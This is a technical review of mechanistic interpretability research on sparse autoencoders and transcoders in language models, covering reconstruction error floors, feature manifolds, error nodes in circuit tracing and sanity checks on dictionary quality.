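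Engels and colleagues had used similarity between directions to find the weekday circle, but this measure worked less well in this comparison. Bhalla and colleagues still call their method a workaround, because a latent that responds to several concepts can make the groups less distinct.

Their evidence that these manifolds are continuous is weaker than their evidence about SAEs. They moved activations smoothly between values at layer 19 and saw smooth changes in the model's output. Gupta and colleagues also saw smooth changes when they moved weekday activations in a layer close to the output, but doing so at layer 2 changed the output in steps. The smooth changes from steering a later layer may therefore reflect how the model turns activations into probabilities, rather than intermediate values that occur in ordinary text.

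### Curvature and the floor at different layers

If manifolds cause error, SAEs should do worse at layers where the activations are more curved. Zaher and colleagues tested this across all 68 layers of Gemma 2 2B and 9B. They estimated each layer's intrinsic dimension from the distances between neighbouring activations. To estimate curvature, they fitted flat spaces to neighbourhoods of 30 and 200 activations and measured how much more variance fell outside the fit in the larger neighbourhoods.

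Curvature alone explained 98% of the variation in the width exponent between layers in the smaller model and 93% in the larger. The relationship also held for blocks of layers left out of the fit, where curvature and intrinsic dimension together predicted the exponent better than any formula based only on depth, with R² of 0.83 and 0.96 in the two models.

However, activations made entirely of sparse, straight features could also score above zero on this measure of curvature. A wider neighbourhood includes tokens with a greater variety of features, which add variance outside the flat space fitted to that neighbourhood. Some of the measured curvature may therefore reflect the number of features that vary within the neighbourhood.

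The link between curvature and slow scaling seems to come mostly from the error floor, since leaving the floor out of the fit lowers the exponent. At the three layers of Gemma 2 2B with enough SAE widths to estimate an exponent, the value fitted without a floor fell from 0.23 to 0.12 as curvature rose. With a floor included, it stayed between 0.38 and 0.40. The more curved layers therefore had higher floors but otherwise scaled almost as fast as the others.

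In the 9B model, layer 20 had the highest floor of the three layers that could be compared. It was also the only one of the three where nonlinear error stayed constant as dictionaries widened, since the error declined somewhat at layers 9 and 31. The model's activations may therefore be easier to reconstruct in general than results from layer 20 suggest.

Intrinsic dimension and curvature rise and fall together in Gemma, so Zaher and colleagues varied them separately in 150 artificial manifolds. Among manifolds with at least seven dimensions, intrinsic dimension explained 82% of the variation in how fast error fell as SAE width increased, and curvature explained 9%. Curvature explained 51% of the variation in the error that remained at the largest width, and intrinsic dimension explained 23%. The SAEs reconstructed completely flat manifolds almost perfectly. Curvature can therefore cause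 residual error even without noise or undiscovered features.

It is less clear whether this residual is a true floor. At a small distance t from the point of contact, a curve of radius R departs from its tangent by about t²/(2R). Zaher and colleagues argue that some of this departure remains even with unlimited latents if too few can be active at once. A d-dimensional surface can curve into as many as d(d + 1)/2 further directions, so following it exactly could take d + d(d + 1)/2 active latents. At the six layers with fitted floors, d is about 15 to 26, so the count would be between 135 and 377, far above the 50 active latents in their comparison.

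But a wider dictionary can also place latents closer together, which shortens t. With unlimited width, an SAE could have a latent pointing at every point of a manifold and reconstruct it exactly with one active latent, as the circle table suggests. A more defensible claim is that curvature makes error fall very slowly as width grows. By the tiling rule above, if one latent is active per point on a 20-dimensional manifold, each doubling of the width would remove only about 7% of the error. In their conclusion, Zaher and colleagues limit their claim to widths that people can train.

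### Larger units, or none

A complete ontology could accommodate most of these findings if its items can have several dimensions, as Engels and colleagues propose:

x = V₁f₁ + V₂f₂ + … + Vₙfₙ

Each fᵢ is a short list of coordinates, such as a position on a circle, and the matrix Vᵢ maps it into activation space. Only a few features are present at once, and their subspaces are nearly perpendicular. If every feature has one dimension, the model reduces to the ordinary sum of directions.

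A complete list of multi-dimensional features can always be rewritten as a list of single directions, because two latents for each axis of a feature's subspace are enough to reconstruct it. The new list is longer, and more of its items must be active at once. Manifolds are therefore not evidence that activations contain anything beyond a finite set of directions. They are a reason to doubt that each direction is a meaningful unit, and they could explain why SAEs with a tight limit on active latents leave an error.

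The larger units also need a size limit, because if a feature could have any number of dimensions, the entire activation would count as one feature and every network would have a complete ontology. The proposal is informative about a network only if the features are sparse and have few dimensions. So far, the evidence for such features is a modest number of examples. Engels and colleagues say it is unclear why they did not find more that were interpretable, and the weekday example now looks more like seven states than a continuous feature.

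A more serious exception comes from small recurrent networks, which read a sequence one token at a time and keep a running memory of it. In *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, Csordás, Potts and colleagues (2024) trained such networks to repeat a sequence. The smallest ones stored each token at a scale that depended on its position. The researchers call this an onion representation because the tokens form layers of different sizes in the same space.

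An invented example shows why a list of directions fails here. Give the letters A and B perpendicular directions, and store the first letter at strength 1, the second at 0.1 and the third at 0.01:

| Sequence | Strength along A | Strength along B |
|---|---|---|
| BAB | 0.1 | 1.01 |
| BBA | 0.01 | 1.1 |
| ABB | 1 | 0.11 |

The contributions still add, but scaling one no longer makes the same feature stronger or weaker. Multiplying a letter's vector by 0.1 instead moves that letter to a later position. This breaks the part of linearity that Olah considers essential. Treating each whole sequence as one feature would avoid the problem, but the number of features would then grow exponentially with sequence length.

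Such a code might leave almost no reconstruction error. An SAE with one latent for A and one for B reconstructs all three activations exactly, although neither latent corresponds to a letter in a particular position. If the SAE ignored strengths below 0.05, it would lose the last letter of BBA, but the resulting error would be less than 0.01% of the activation's squared length. A network could therefore violate the feature ontology without producing a noticeable reconstruction error.

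Csordás and colleagues found that larger recurrent networks learned linear representations for the same task. The smaller networks' nonlinear representations disprove the claim that all neural networks store everything as directions, but they are weak evidence about large language models, which have far more dimensions.

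## Unexplained terms in traced circuits

Measuring the error at one layer shows that the model uses some of what an SAE misses, but not which computations depend on it. Circuit tracing follows the influence of latents in early layers on latents in later ones, and finally on the output. Since latents never fully account for an activation, researchers add the unexplained part to the circuit as a separate term, called an error node.

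Error nodes often account for a substantial share of the influence in a traced circuit, and removing them can ruin the model's performance. Part of the network's computation may not be organised as features, but missing features or errors in the dictionary could have the same effect. Two papers from October and November 2026 give new reasons to think the dictionaries are at fault.

### Exact on one prompt

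Recent circuit tracing mostly uses transcoders instead of SAEs. A transcoder is a sparse dictionary that predicts an MLP block's output from its input, so it approximates the block's computation, whereas an SAE only represents the resulting activations. Hanna and Ameisen (2026) explain in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* that researchers build a circuit by replacing every MLP block with its transcoder, then adding back the difference between the block's true output and the transcoder's output on the chosen prompt. Researchers also fix the attention patterns (how much each token draws on earlier ones) and the scaling factors in the normalisation layers. Latents then affect each other linearly, so each direct effect can be computed exactly.

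A local replacement model adds back the difference between the original model's activations and their reconstructions on one prompt, so it matches the original perfectly on that prompt. This match is not evidence that the dictionary is good, because even random latents would match with the difference added back. The added terms would be wrong on any other prompt.

An invented model with two layers and two-dimensional activations shows how influence flows. A token enters as (2, 0). Layer 1 adds (2, 1), bringing the activation to (4, 1). The layer's transcoder explains (2, 0) of that addition as latent A at strength 2 along (1, 0), leaving an error of (0, 1). In layer 2, the strength of latent B is half the first coordinate plus the second, or 3. Layer 2 adds (0, 4), of which latent B explains (0, 3), leaving another error of (0, 1). The final activation is (4, 5), and the output is its second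 coordinate, 5.

| Receiving node | From the token | From latent A | From latent B | From layer 1's error | From layer 2's error | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latent A | 2 | | | | | 2 |
| Latent B | 1 | 1 | | 1 | | 3 |
| Output | 0 | 0 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 5 |

Error nodes supply 2 of the 5 units of output directly. They also supply a third of latent B's strength, so they account for 1 of the 3 units that latent B passes on. In total, 60% of the output comes from error nodes and 40% from the token. Without the error nodes, latent B's strength would drop from 3 to 2 and the output from 5 to 2.

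An error node has no inputs in the graph. The error at layer 1 must also depend on the token, but the graph doesn't show how, so the explanation stops at the error node.

### Removing error nodes

In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) included error nodes in circuits built from SAE latents. They trained SAEs with about 33,000 latents on the attention output, MLP output and residual stream at each layer of the six-layer Pythia-70M. The SAEs left 1–15% of the variance unexplained.

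The model had to choose the right verb form in sentences such as "The secretaries near the cars have". For each node, Marks and colleagues estimated how much the model's preference would change if the node took its value from a sentence whose subject had the opposite number. They kept the most important nodes, set all others to their average values, and measured

faithfulness = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

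Here m is the preference for one verb form over the other, C is the circuit, M is the full model, and ∅ is the model with every node set to its average. A score of 1 means the circuit does as well as the full model.

Circuits of fewer than 100 nodes recovered most of the performance when they could include error nodes. Removing all the residual stream's error nodes severely disrupted the model and limited the performance of even large circuits. Removing the error nodes of the attention and MLP blocks did less damage. *RelP* (2025) found the same pattern with a different way of estimating importance. *What is the functional role of SAE errors?* reports that removing the residual stream's error nodes in Gemma 2 2B completely destroyed performance.

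This difference doesn't show that the residual stream has more missing features. Removing the stream's error deletes whatever the SAE missed from all earlier layers, while removing an MLP's error affects only one block's contribution. Marks and colleagues call the result unsurprising.

They also tried the reverse, removing the circuit and keeping the rest of the model. Removing a few nodes was enough to eliminate performance, even when every error node stayed in place. The error nodes therefore do not provide a second, complete route to the answer. The model seems to need both the latents and the error nodes on this task.

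Average scores can hide failures on individual prompts. In the Gemma experiment, a circuit of about 1,000 nodes had an average faithfulness of 0.83. When the full model gives the candidate verbs similar probabilities, the score's denominator is close to zero and the score can become extreme. Restricting the test to the third of prompts where the model gave the correct verb a much higher probability lowered the average to 0.53. The circuit worked well on about half of these prompts and failed almost completely on the rest.

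### Cross-layer transcoders

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, introduced the cross-layer transcoder for this work at Anthropic. Each latent takes its input from the residual stream at one layer but can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and every later one. The predicted output of the MLP block at layer ℓ is

ŷ(ℓ) = Σ (j ≤ ℓ) D(j→ℓ) h(j)

where h(j) holds the strengths of the latents at layer j, and D(j→ℓ) holds the directions along which they write at layer ℓ. The largest dictionaries had these results:

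| Model | Latents | Active per token | Reconstruction error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18-layer research model | 10 million | 88 | 11.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 30 million | 235 | 21.7% |

Ameisen and colleagues tested how well latents alone could replace the MLP blocks by dropping the error terms from the 18-layer model. Without them, the model's most likely next token matched the original's on about 50% of prompts. They tested only prompts where the original was correct but less than 80% confident, which excluded the easy cases. Errors also build up from one replaced layer to the next. The dictionary is far from a full substitute for the MLP blocks, but the 50% match rate does not mean that half of the features are missing.

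Two scores measure how much of a graph the latents explain. Both use the absolute size of each contribution, rescaled so that the inputs to each node sum to 1. The strength of a path is the product of the rescaled contributions along it.

- The **replacement score** is the total strength of the paths that run from the prompt's tokens to the output, as opposed to paths that start at an error node.
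- The **completeness score** is the share of each node's input that does not come from error nodes, averaged over nodes with more weight on those that influence the output more.

In the invented model above, the replacement score is 0.40 and the completeness score is 0.67. The completeness score is higher because it gives credit for a partly explained path. Ameisen and colleagues give both scores for one prompt, using two dictionaries with 10 million latents each:

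| Dictionary | Completeness | Replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-layer transcoder | 0.80 | 0.61 |
| Separate transcoder for each layer | 0.78 | 0.37 |

The two dictionaries explain almost the same share of each node's input, so the large gap in replacement scores probably comes from the number of steps in their paths. If error nodes supplied a fifth of the input at every step, 64% of the influence would remain after two steps, but only 41% after four. In graphs for an analogy about capital cities, the average path had 2.3 steps with the cross-layer transcoder and 3.7 with separate transcoders.

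Cross-layer transcoders shorten paths by merging repeated steps. When the model is given "Zagreb" and "Croatia" and asked to match "Copenhagen", the graph from separate transcoders contains a seven-step path made up entirely of Copenhagen latents. The cross-layer graph reduces these to latents in layer 1. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that the original model may go through the longer sequence, in which case the shorter graph describes a different mechanism. A higher replacement score can thus come from a simpler graph without any new features.

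Both scores also improved with dictionary size, though with diminishing returns. One would expect this if some of the error consists of undiscovered features, and Ameisen and colleagues give small dictionaries as one reason for the "dark matter" in their graphs.

The unexplained remainder can contain an entire mechanism. When a user asked for malware in a message with scrambled spelling and capitals, Claude 3.5 Haiku refused. Ameisen and colleagues could not trace what triggered the refusal because almost every node on the scrambled words was an error node. They note that a dictionary is likely to do badly on text so unlike its usual input. The model may have represented the scrambled words with rare features, or with familiar ones that the transcoder failed to detect, so the example does not show that the model handled them without features.

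Some missing explanations never appear as error nodes. Because the method fixes attention patterns, a graph shows what information moved between tokens but not why. If a text mentions Aunt Sally and later breaks off after "Aunt", the graph shows that the model predicts "Sally" because the name came earlier. Even with a replacement score of 1, the graph would omit the interesting step, which is that attention selected "Sally" because it had followed "Aunt" before.

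### Open replications

According to Neuronpedia, a platform for exploring latents, researchers from EleutherAI, Goodfire, Google DeepMind and other organisations have since worked with Anthropic to replicate and extend these methods. In *CLT-Forge*, Draye, Palit and colleagues (2026) released software for training cross-layer transcoders and tested it on GPT-2 and Llama 3.2 1B. Their dictionaries explained roughly 70–80% of the variance, with a replacement score of about 0.8 and a completeness score of about 0.95.

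These scores are well above those in Anthropic's example, even though the dictionaries left about twice as much variance unexplained as the one for the 18-layer model. The models are smaller, and the prompts may be easier. One of the GPT-2 graphs, with a replacement score of 0.77, traces how the model completes "The opposite of 'large' is". Replacement scores from different models and prompts are therefore poor evidence about which dictionary is closer to complete.

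An incomplete circuit can still identify a real mechanism. Hanna and Ameisen traced how Qwen-3 models choose between "a" and "an" before naming a profession. They found latents for the upcoming word, such as "accountant", that helped produce the right article. When a model failed to choose "an" where it was needed, multiplying these latents by five made "an" much more likely.

### Interference as a source of residue

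Computation in superposition could produce an error that looks like noise, because a layer that computes new features from measurements of old ones can write the interference between them into its output.

An invented example shows how large this effect can be. Suppose an activation with 2,304 dimensions, as in Gemma 2 2B, contains 60 features at strength 1, all in random directions. A layer measures these features and 10,000 absent ones. Each measurement of an absent feature should be zero, but interference typically makes it about ±0.16 (√(60/2304)). The layer subtracts a threshold from every measurement, sets negative results to zero, and writes each remaining value along a new random direction.

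| Threshold | Absent features that leak through | Share of the output's squared length due to leaks | Average strength left for a present feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5,000 | 68% | 1.0 |
| 0.2 | 1,080 | 22% | 0.8 |
| 0.3 | 320 | 7% | 0.7 |
| 0.5 | 10 | 0.2% | 0.5 |

A higher threshold removes more interference but also weakens the features that are present, a tradeoff that Shi and colleagues describe for nonlinear decoders. A network might therefore let some interference through. With a threshold of 0.2, the output would contain more than a thousand weak traces, far more than an SAE with 60 active latents could represent, and widening the dictionary would hardly help.

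Every trace in this example lies along a feature's direction, and the 60 features present determine all the traces. The residue would therefore be compatible with a fixed list of features, but it would violate the requirement that only a few be active at once. A defender of complete ontologies could reply that the traces are unimportant, which would be reasonable if later layers filtered them out.

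Ameisen and colleagues found possible signs of interference between their latents. A significant proportion of the strongest positive connections in the 18-layer model linked latents that never fired together in about 150 million tokens. They treat this as only suggestive, because a larger sample might include tokens where both fire.

An error node's influence is not enough to tell whether the error comes from interference or a missing feature. The node's direct effect on a latent is a single number, which depends on the error's component along the direction that the latent detects. One missing feature of strength 2, at a cosine of 0.5 to that direction, contributes 1, and a thousand small interference terms can add up to the same amount.

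Taking absolute values makes the problem worse. Suppose a latent receives 2 from another latent, 0.5 from one error node and −0.5 from a second. The errors cancel, but they still count as a third of its input. Random error contributions would average out in the model's computation but always lower the replacement score.

Even when error terms carry specific information, they are not conclusive evidence of missing features. Copying error terms between sentences changed which verb form Gemma 2 2B favoured, and a missing feature for plural subjects would explain this. But interference depends on which features are present, so the errors it leaves could also differ systematically between singular and plural subjects.

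*What is the functional role of SAE errors?* offers another explanation, based on Anthropic's idea of cross-layer superposition. Several layers may compute a feature together, with error nodes holding the intermediate steps. The researchers call their version of this hypothesis deliberately naive. In the circuit for sentences such as "The girls that the assistants hate", the most important error nodes are at the last word before the verb.

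This is a concrete proposal for computation that is not organised as features, but intermediate steps alone would not establish it. An SAE could learn a step's direction if the step used the same direction whenever it occurred, and occurred rarely enough. That direction would then belong on the list of features, even if nobody could say what it meant. The proposal counts against a complete list only if the intermediate results are spread over many directions or vary too much between contexts for any fixed set of latents to describe them.

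### Transcoder latents that copy neurons

An MLP block has a fixed set of neurons, each of which computes one number and writes it along one direction. The block's output is therefore exactly the sum of its neurons' contributions, so a circuit that includes every neuron needs no error nodes for MLP blocks.

Researchers turned to learned dictionaries because neurons are polysemantic and circuits seemed to need too many of them. Marks and colleagues needed about 1,500 neurons to explain half of Pythia's performance on the verb tasks. But *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) found that, with newer tracing methods, neuron circuits can in some settings be as sparse and faithful as circuits of learned latents.

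Shabalin and Piotrowski (October 2026) followed this up in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* by comparing neurons with the latents of 13 open transcoders for Gemma, Qwen and Llama models. They call a latent a neuron feature if the directions it detects and writes along both closely match those of the same neuron. In the late layers of Gemma 3, neuron features made up 6% of the dictionary for the smallest model and 37% for the largest. Because they fire so often, they accounted for 58% and 83% of all latent activations, respectively.

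Shabalin and Piotrowski then tested whether transcoders respond to small changes in their input as the MLP block does by comparing their Jacobians, the matrices that describe these responses. At layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B, the cosine between the two Jacobians was about 0.3. Neuron features alone matched that figure, while all the other latents together reached only about 0.05. Those other latents improve the reconstruction but contribute little to reproducing the block's local computation.

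Widening a transcoder may therefore move some of the variance from the error node to latents that do not correspond to steps in the model's computation. The graph would look more complete, and its replacement score might rise, without a better account of that computation.

Experiments with neurons also show more clearly that some of the unexplained variance matters little. Shabalin and Piotrowski kept only the most active neurons and passed their combined output through a trained linear map. This left more variance unexplained than transcoders did, but changed the model's predictions less, as measured by KL divergence. The comparison may favour neurons, because the researchers trained the map partly to reduce KL. Karvonen's experiments on SAEs suggest that such training alone can considerably reduce the effect of reconstruction error on predictions.

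Neurons are not obviously the right list either. Their strongest activations were about as interpretable as those of transcoder latents, but their weaker ones mixed several meanings. In tests of specific two-word phrases, the best transcoder latent fired on the intended phrase in 76% of cases, while neurons did so in almost none. When Gemma 3 4B translated the Russian word for "red", three polysemantic neurons were active, and the transcoder combined neurons into latents that responded only to red.

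Shabalin and Piotrowski are unsure whether the model represents such extra features. Their main results cover transcoders for single layers of dense models. In preliminary tests on two cross-layer transcoders, latents that wrote more strongly to later layers resembled neurons less, which may mean those connections are not faithful to the model. Neurons also cannot provide an exact list for the residual stream, where removing error nodes does the most damage.

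### Latents near the cutoff

An attribution graph treats each error node as a constant, but the error changes when researchers intervene on a latent. In November 2026, Li studied this in *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin*, using TopK SAEs for two small Pythia models. The graph predicts how an intervention will change the scores a TopK SAE uses to select its latents, but assumes that the same latents remain active.

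Suppose the weakest active latent has a score of 1.02 and the strongest inactive one has a score of 0.99. An intervention lowers the first score by 0.02 and raises the second by 0.02. The first latent becomes inactive, so its strength drops from 1.02 to 0, and the second becomes active, so its strength rises from 0 to 1.01. If their directions are perpendicular, the reconstruction moves by a distance of 1.44, even though the activation may hardly have changed. The error must then move by nearly the same distance in the opposite direction.

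Li found that setting one latent to zero changed which latents were active at the next layer in 74–89% of cases, depending on the pair of SAEs. Latents that switched on or off accounted for most of the change in latent strengths. Their combined effect on the reconstruction was typically 1.25 to 1.72 times as large as the change in the activation, and a change in the reconstruction error cancelled the excess.

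On one pair of Pythia-70M SAEs, the standard graph's median error in predicting the next layer's strengths was 74% of the size of the true change. Applying the TopK rule again to the predicted scores reduced this to 12%. But inserting the more accurate strengths into the model, while keeping the original error term, gave worse predictions of its verb preferences:

| Prediction | Average error in the change of verb preference |
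|---|---|
| Standard graph | 0.146 |
| No change at all | 0.237 |
| Graph that selects latents again | 0.285 |

The corrected graph includes the jumps in latent strengths but omits the matching change in the error, so its reconstruction moves too far. Part of an error node's influence can therefore come from the SAE's cutoff rather than from a missing feature or a separate computation by the model.

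The effect's size depends on the type of dictionary. In an SAE with a ReLU encoder, the latents' strengths rise gradually from zero, and latents that switched on or off accounted for only about 5% of the change. Li did not test cross-layer transcoders. Anthropic's use JumpReLU, so their latents also jump when they cross a threshold, but one latent can switch on without displacing another.

Leaving out changes in the reconstruction error makes predictions especially inaccurate over several layers. Li predicted the effect of an intervention across two layers by passing only the change in latent strengths through the middle SAE. The prediction error at the final SAE was 88% of the true change with the standard graph, and almost 100% when Li selected latents again. Passing the change in the full activation through both layers reduced the prediction error to about 5%.

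## Why a small error does not show that the features are right

A small reconstruction error is weak evidence that a dictionary has found most of a network's features, though researchers often treat it as a sign of this. When one direction accounts for nearly all the variance, an SAE can explain 99.96% of the total and still miss a third of the variance outside that direction. Two SAEs with the same error can also share fewer than half of their latents. The error is more useful for comparing similar dictionaries on the same activations, particularly with a random dictionary as a baseline.

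### When one direction holds most of the variance

Massive activations, a few unusually large values, can concentrate up to 99.9% of a layer's variance in one direction. A low fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) may therefore mean only that an SAE reconstructs that direction well. Delisle and Tan measured how much error this hides, using fairly small SAEs with 64 active latents and four latents per activation dimension.

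FVU is an average over directions, weighted by their variance. If w is the dominant direction's share of the variance, then

FVU = w · FVU_dominant + (1 − w) · FVU_rest

The SAEs rebuild the dominant direction almost perfectly, so the first term is close to zero. This leaves

FVU_rest ≈ FVU / (1 − w)

In GPT-2, w is about 0.97, so all the other directions together hold about 3% of the variance. The reported FVU is about 0.4%, so the SAE misses 0.4/3, or about 13%, of the variance in those directions. The unrounded figures give 14.1%, which matches the direct measurement.

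| Model | Variance on one direction | Reported FVU | FVU outside that direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 96.9% | 0.44% | 14.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 96.7% | 0.83% | 25.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 99.9% | 0.04% | 33.0% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 77.6% | 4.7% | 20.8% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 69.3% | 6.7% | 21.7% |

The Qwen SAE has by far the best reported score in this table, but it is the worst outside the dominant direction. Delisle and Tan report that the SAEs miss 12–33% of the variance there, depending on the model. The SAEs had still learned a good deal. In GPT-2, the SAE leaves 14% of the variance outside the dominant direction unexplained, while describing each token by its 64 largest components along fixed perpendicular axes leaves 36%.

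Delisle and Tan also tried subtracting the dominant direction before training and adding it back to the reconstruction. On Qwen, this cut the error in the other directions by 34% and the extra loss from inserting the reconstruction by 44%. When a token has a massive activation, a standard SAE uses about 63 of its 64 active latents for directions partly aligned with the dominant one. Removing that direction frees those latents to represent the rest of the activation. In the other models the error fell by only 1–5%, so massive activations hide most of this error but do not cause it.

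The correction is also small for many published SAEs. For Google's Gemma Scope SAEs, the FVU outside the dominant direction was typically 1.02 to 1.05 times the reported figure, so the error floors and the linear and nonlinear errors that researchers measured on those SAEs need little adjustment. Llama Scope and OpenAI's GPT-2 SAEs had similar ratios, partly because of preprocessing. OpenAI's SAEs normalise each activation first, and for one of them the ratio is 1.03 on normalised activations but 10.9 on the original ones. The effect also depends on the layer, since the largest direction holds only 11% of the variance at the last layer of Pythia-1.4B.

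Even when FVU is corrected for one direction, which SAE looks more complete still depends on how much weight each direction gets. Delisle and Tan also rescaled Qwen's activations before training to even out the variance across directions. This reduced the error outside the dominant direction by 39% but multiplied the total error by 2.4.

### Random directions also reconstruct well

An SAE can also score well with the wrong directions. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) built artificial activations from 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions, with an average of 20 present at a time. They trained four SAE designs on these activations: TopK, JumpReLU, Matryoshka and BatchTopK, which limits active latents per batch of tokens instead of per token. Every SAE had the correct number of latents and the correct L0.

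When all features were equally common, TopK found 99.9% of them. The other three designs found almost none, yet explained about 67% of the variance. For BatchTopK, only 3 of the 3,200 features had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with any latent.

Korznikov and colleagues then gave the features very uneven frequencies, as real features probably have. All four designs explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK found 43% of the features and the other three found 7–9%, largely the most common ones. Finding those common features accounts for part of the 71%, because the most common 8% of features supply about 55% of the variance at the frequencies they used. The rest of the explained variance must come from latents that match no true feature.

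But 67% is not a strong score in this setting. By a rough calculation, one can explain about 60% of any activation's squared length by choosing the 20 best-matching directions from 3,200 uniformly random ones in 100 dimensions and rescaling their sum. The three failing designs therefore barely beat a random dictionary. The experiment shows that an explained variance of 67% can be almost no evidence that an SAE has found features, but it does not show that an SAE could reconstruct activations much better than chance without finding any.

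They also tested real activations, mainly from layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, with SAEs of 73,728 latents. They compared ordinary training with versions in which part of the SAE stayed random. These are the results for BatchTopK with 160 active latents:

| Dictionary | Variance explained | Concept detection | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 85% | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Decoder stays within a cosine of 0.8 of its random start | 79% | 0.66 | 0.73 |
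| Decoder frozen at random directions | 43% | 0.67 | 0.56 |
| Encoder frozen at random directions | 48% | 0.64 | 0.64 |

Concept detection is the accuracy of the single best latent for properties such as a text's language or sentiment, where guessing gives 0.5. The editing test copies latent strengths from one token to another, for instance to make the model place Paris in Japan without changing what language it thinks Parisians speak. (The rough calculation above predicts about 40% explained variance for the frozen random decoder, close to the 43% in the table.)

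Korznikov and colleagues also tested automatic descriptions of the latents. The descriptions predicted when a latent would fire, with 90% accuracy for the fully trained SAE and 88% for the one whose decoder stayed near its random start. The researchers conclude that these tests cannot show that an SAE has learned meaningful features.

Most of the near-matches come from the decoder that could still move, and it could move quite far. A latent with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting direction can have a cosine of up to 0.6 to some learned direction, whereas two random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.02. Its encoder was also free to learn when each latent should fire, which is what the descriptions test. Korznikov and colleagues correctly calculate that a random starting direction will almost never have a cosine of 0.8 or more with a given true feature,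 but the trained latent can still contain a lot of that feature.

A stricter limit weakens this objection but does not remove it. With the cosine held above 0.95, the learned part can be at most 0.31. Explained variance fell to 69%, but concept detection still scored 0.64 and editing 0.68. Fixing the encoder reduced interpretability more, with only about 30% of its latents having descriptions that were more than 70% accurate.

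Training also helped more consistently than "matching random baselines" suggests. In all 30 comparisons, which covered two models, fully trained SAEs explained significantly more variance than partly random ones. They were significantly better at concept detection in 21 comparisons and at editing in 20. Explained variance was therefore the most reliable measure for telling the two kinds of SAE apart, but it could not show that the trained SAEs' features were right.

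### Networks that have learned nothing

Another test is to randomise the weights of the language model instead of those of the SAE. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on copies with randomised weights. In many settings, the SAEs for random models reconstructed activations about as well as those for trained models, and their latents had similar interpretability scores. The difference in interpretability scores was clearer for small models than for large ones.

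As a control, Heap and colleagues replaced each token's input vector with new random noise each time the token occurred. Interpretability fell almost to chance, and reconstruction was often much worse. SAEs therefore reconstruct some activations better than others, and consistent input vectors seem to matter a great deal.

A likely explanation is that text is already sparse. A random network gives the word "often" the same input vector each time, and if its layers mostly preserve that pattern, an SAE can learn a latent for the word. Heap and colleagues suggest this, but also consider that random layers may themselves create sparse structure. In either case, the SAE could be describing the network correctly. A random network might even have a nearly complete list of sparse features, roughly one per token, without having learned anything.

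A low error is therefore weak evidence about what training has added to a model. The kinds of latents are more informative. Heap and colleagues measured how widely each latent's activity was spread over different tokens. In trained models, the spread increased in later layers, as one would expect if later features are more abstract. In random models, most latents still responded to only one or a few tokens, even in later layers.

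*SAEBench* (2025), a collection of tests for SAEs, gives a partial reply. On most of its tests that use labelled concepts, SAEs for the trained Pythia-1B did significantly better than SAEs for a random version. The trained model's SAEs scored only slightly higher on interpretability, and the random model's SAEs did better on a test of whether removing a few latents disrupts one concept without affecting others. Comparing the two models is difficult because even probes trained directly on a random model's activations detect concepts less well.

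### The same error from different dictionaries

If a network had one true list of features and SAEs recovered it, separate training runs should produce the same latents. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs on identical data and changed only the random starting weights. They paired the latents of two SAEs and counted a pair as shared if the two latents' encoder directions had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 and their decoder directions did too. SAEs with 131,000 latents trained on an MLP block of Llama 3 8B shared 30% of their latents, and SAEs with about 33,000 latents trained on Pythia-160M shared 42%.

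Many of the unshared latents had accurate descriptions, so each run seems to miss interpretable features that appear in another. The overlap was smaller for wider SAEs and grew with longer training. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE divides activation space in a useful way but does not give a universal list of what the model uses.

Some Pythia latents must reappear reliably across runs while others almost never do. If every latent had the same 42% chance of appearing in any other run, only about 1% would be missing from all eight other SAEs that Paulo and Belrose trained, but about 35% were.

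Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, confirmed this split with 96 SAEs on GPT-2. On average, a latent reappeared in about 75% of the other runs, but most latents reappeared in either nearly all of them or almost none. The researchers removed four times as many unstable latents as stable ones, to allow for how often latents fire, but removing the unstable ones still did much less damage to the reconstruction and the model's predictions. Descriptions of unstable latents mentioned fragments of words in 39% of cases, compared with 11% for stable ones.

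This is a reasonable defence of SAEs, because the part of the dictionary that affects the error most is also the most reproducible. Gerasimov and colleagues also argue that the unstable latents are not just noise. These latents differ individually between runs but together cover similar subspaces, so two SAEs may have learned different axes for the same region. An SAE that tiles a feature manifold could vary between runs for the same reason.

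Some overlap between such large subspaces is inevitable. The unstable latents effectively span around 60% of GPT-2's 768 dimensions, and a random subspace of that size would capture 60% of a typical vector. Delisle and Tan compare agreement between runs with chance for a related group, the latents most aligned with the dominant direction. In both models they tested, the runs shared more structure than expected by chance, but their subspaces were far from identical. On a scale where 1 means identical subspaces, agreement was 0.68 in GPT-2, where 0.59 was expected by chance, and 0.36 in Qwen, where 0.04 was expected.

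Two SAEs can also reconstruct the dominant direction with equal error but different dictionaries. Suppose the direction is (1, 0, 0) and an activation is (8, 0, 0). One SAE can use latents (0.8, 0.6, 0) and (0.8, −0.6, 0), each at strength 5, so that their second coordinates cancel. Another can use (0.8, 0, 0.6) and (0.8, 0, −0.6) at the same strength. Both reconstructions are perfect, but the cosine between a latent from one SAE and a latent from the other is 0.64, too low to count as a match.

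These latents also look misleadingly important. Removing one from the first pair leaves (4, −3, 0) or (4, 3, 0), which has a component that the original activation lacked. When Delisle and Tan ranked latents by how much their removal raised the loss, about 47 of the top 50 in GPT-2 had no match in another run, compared with about 27 of 50 latents chosen at random.

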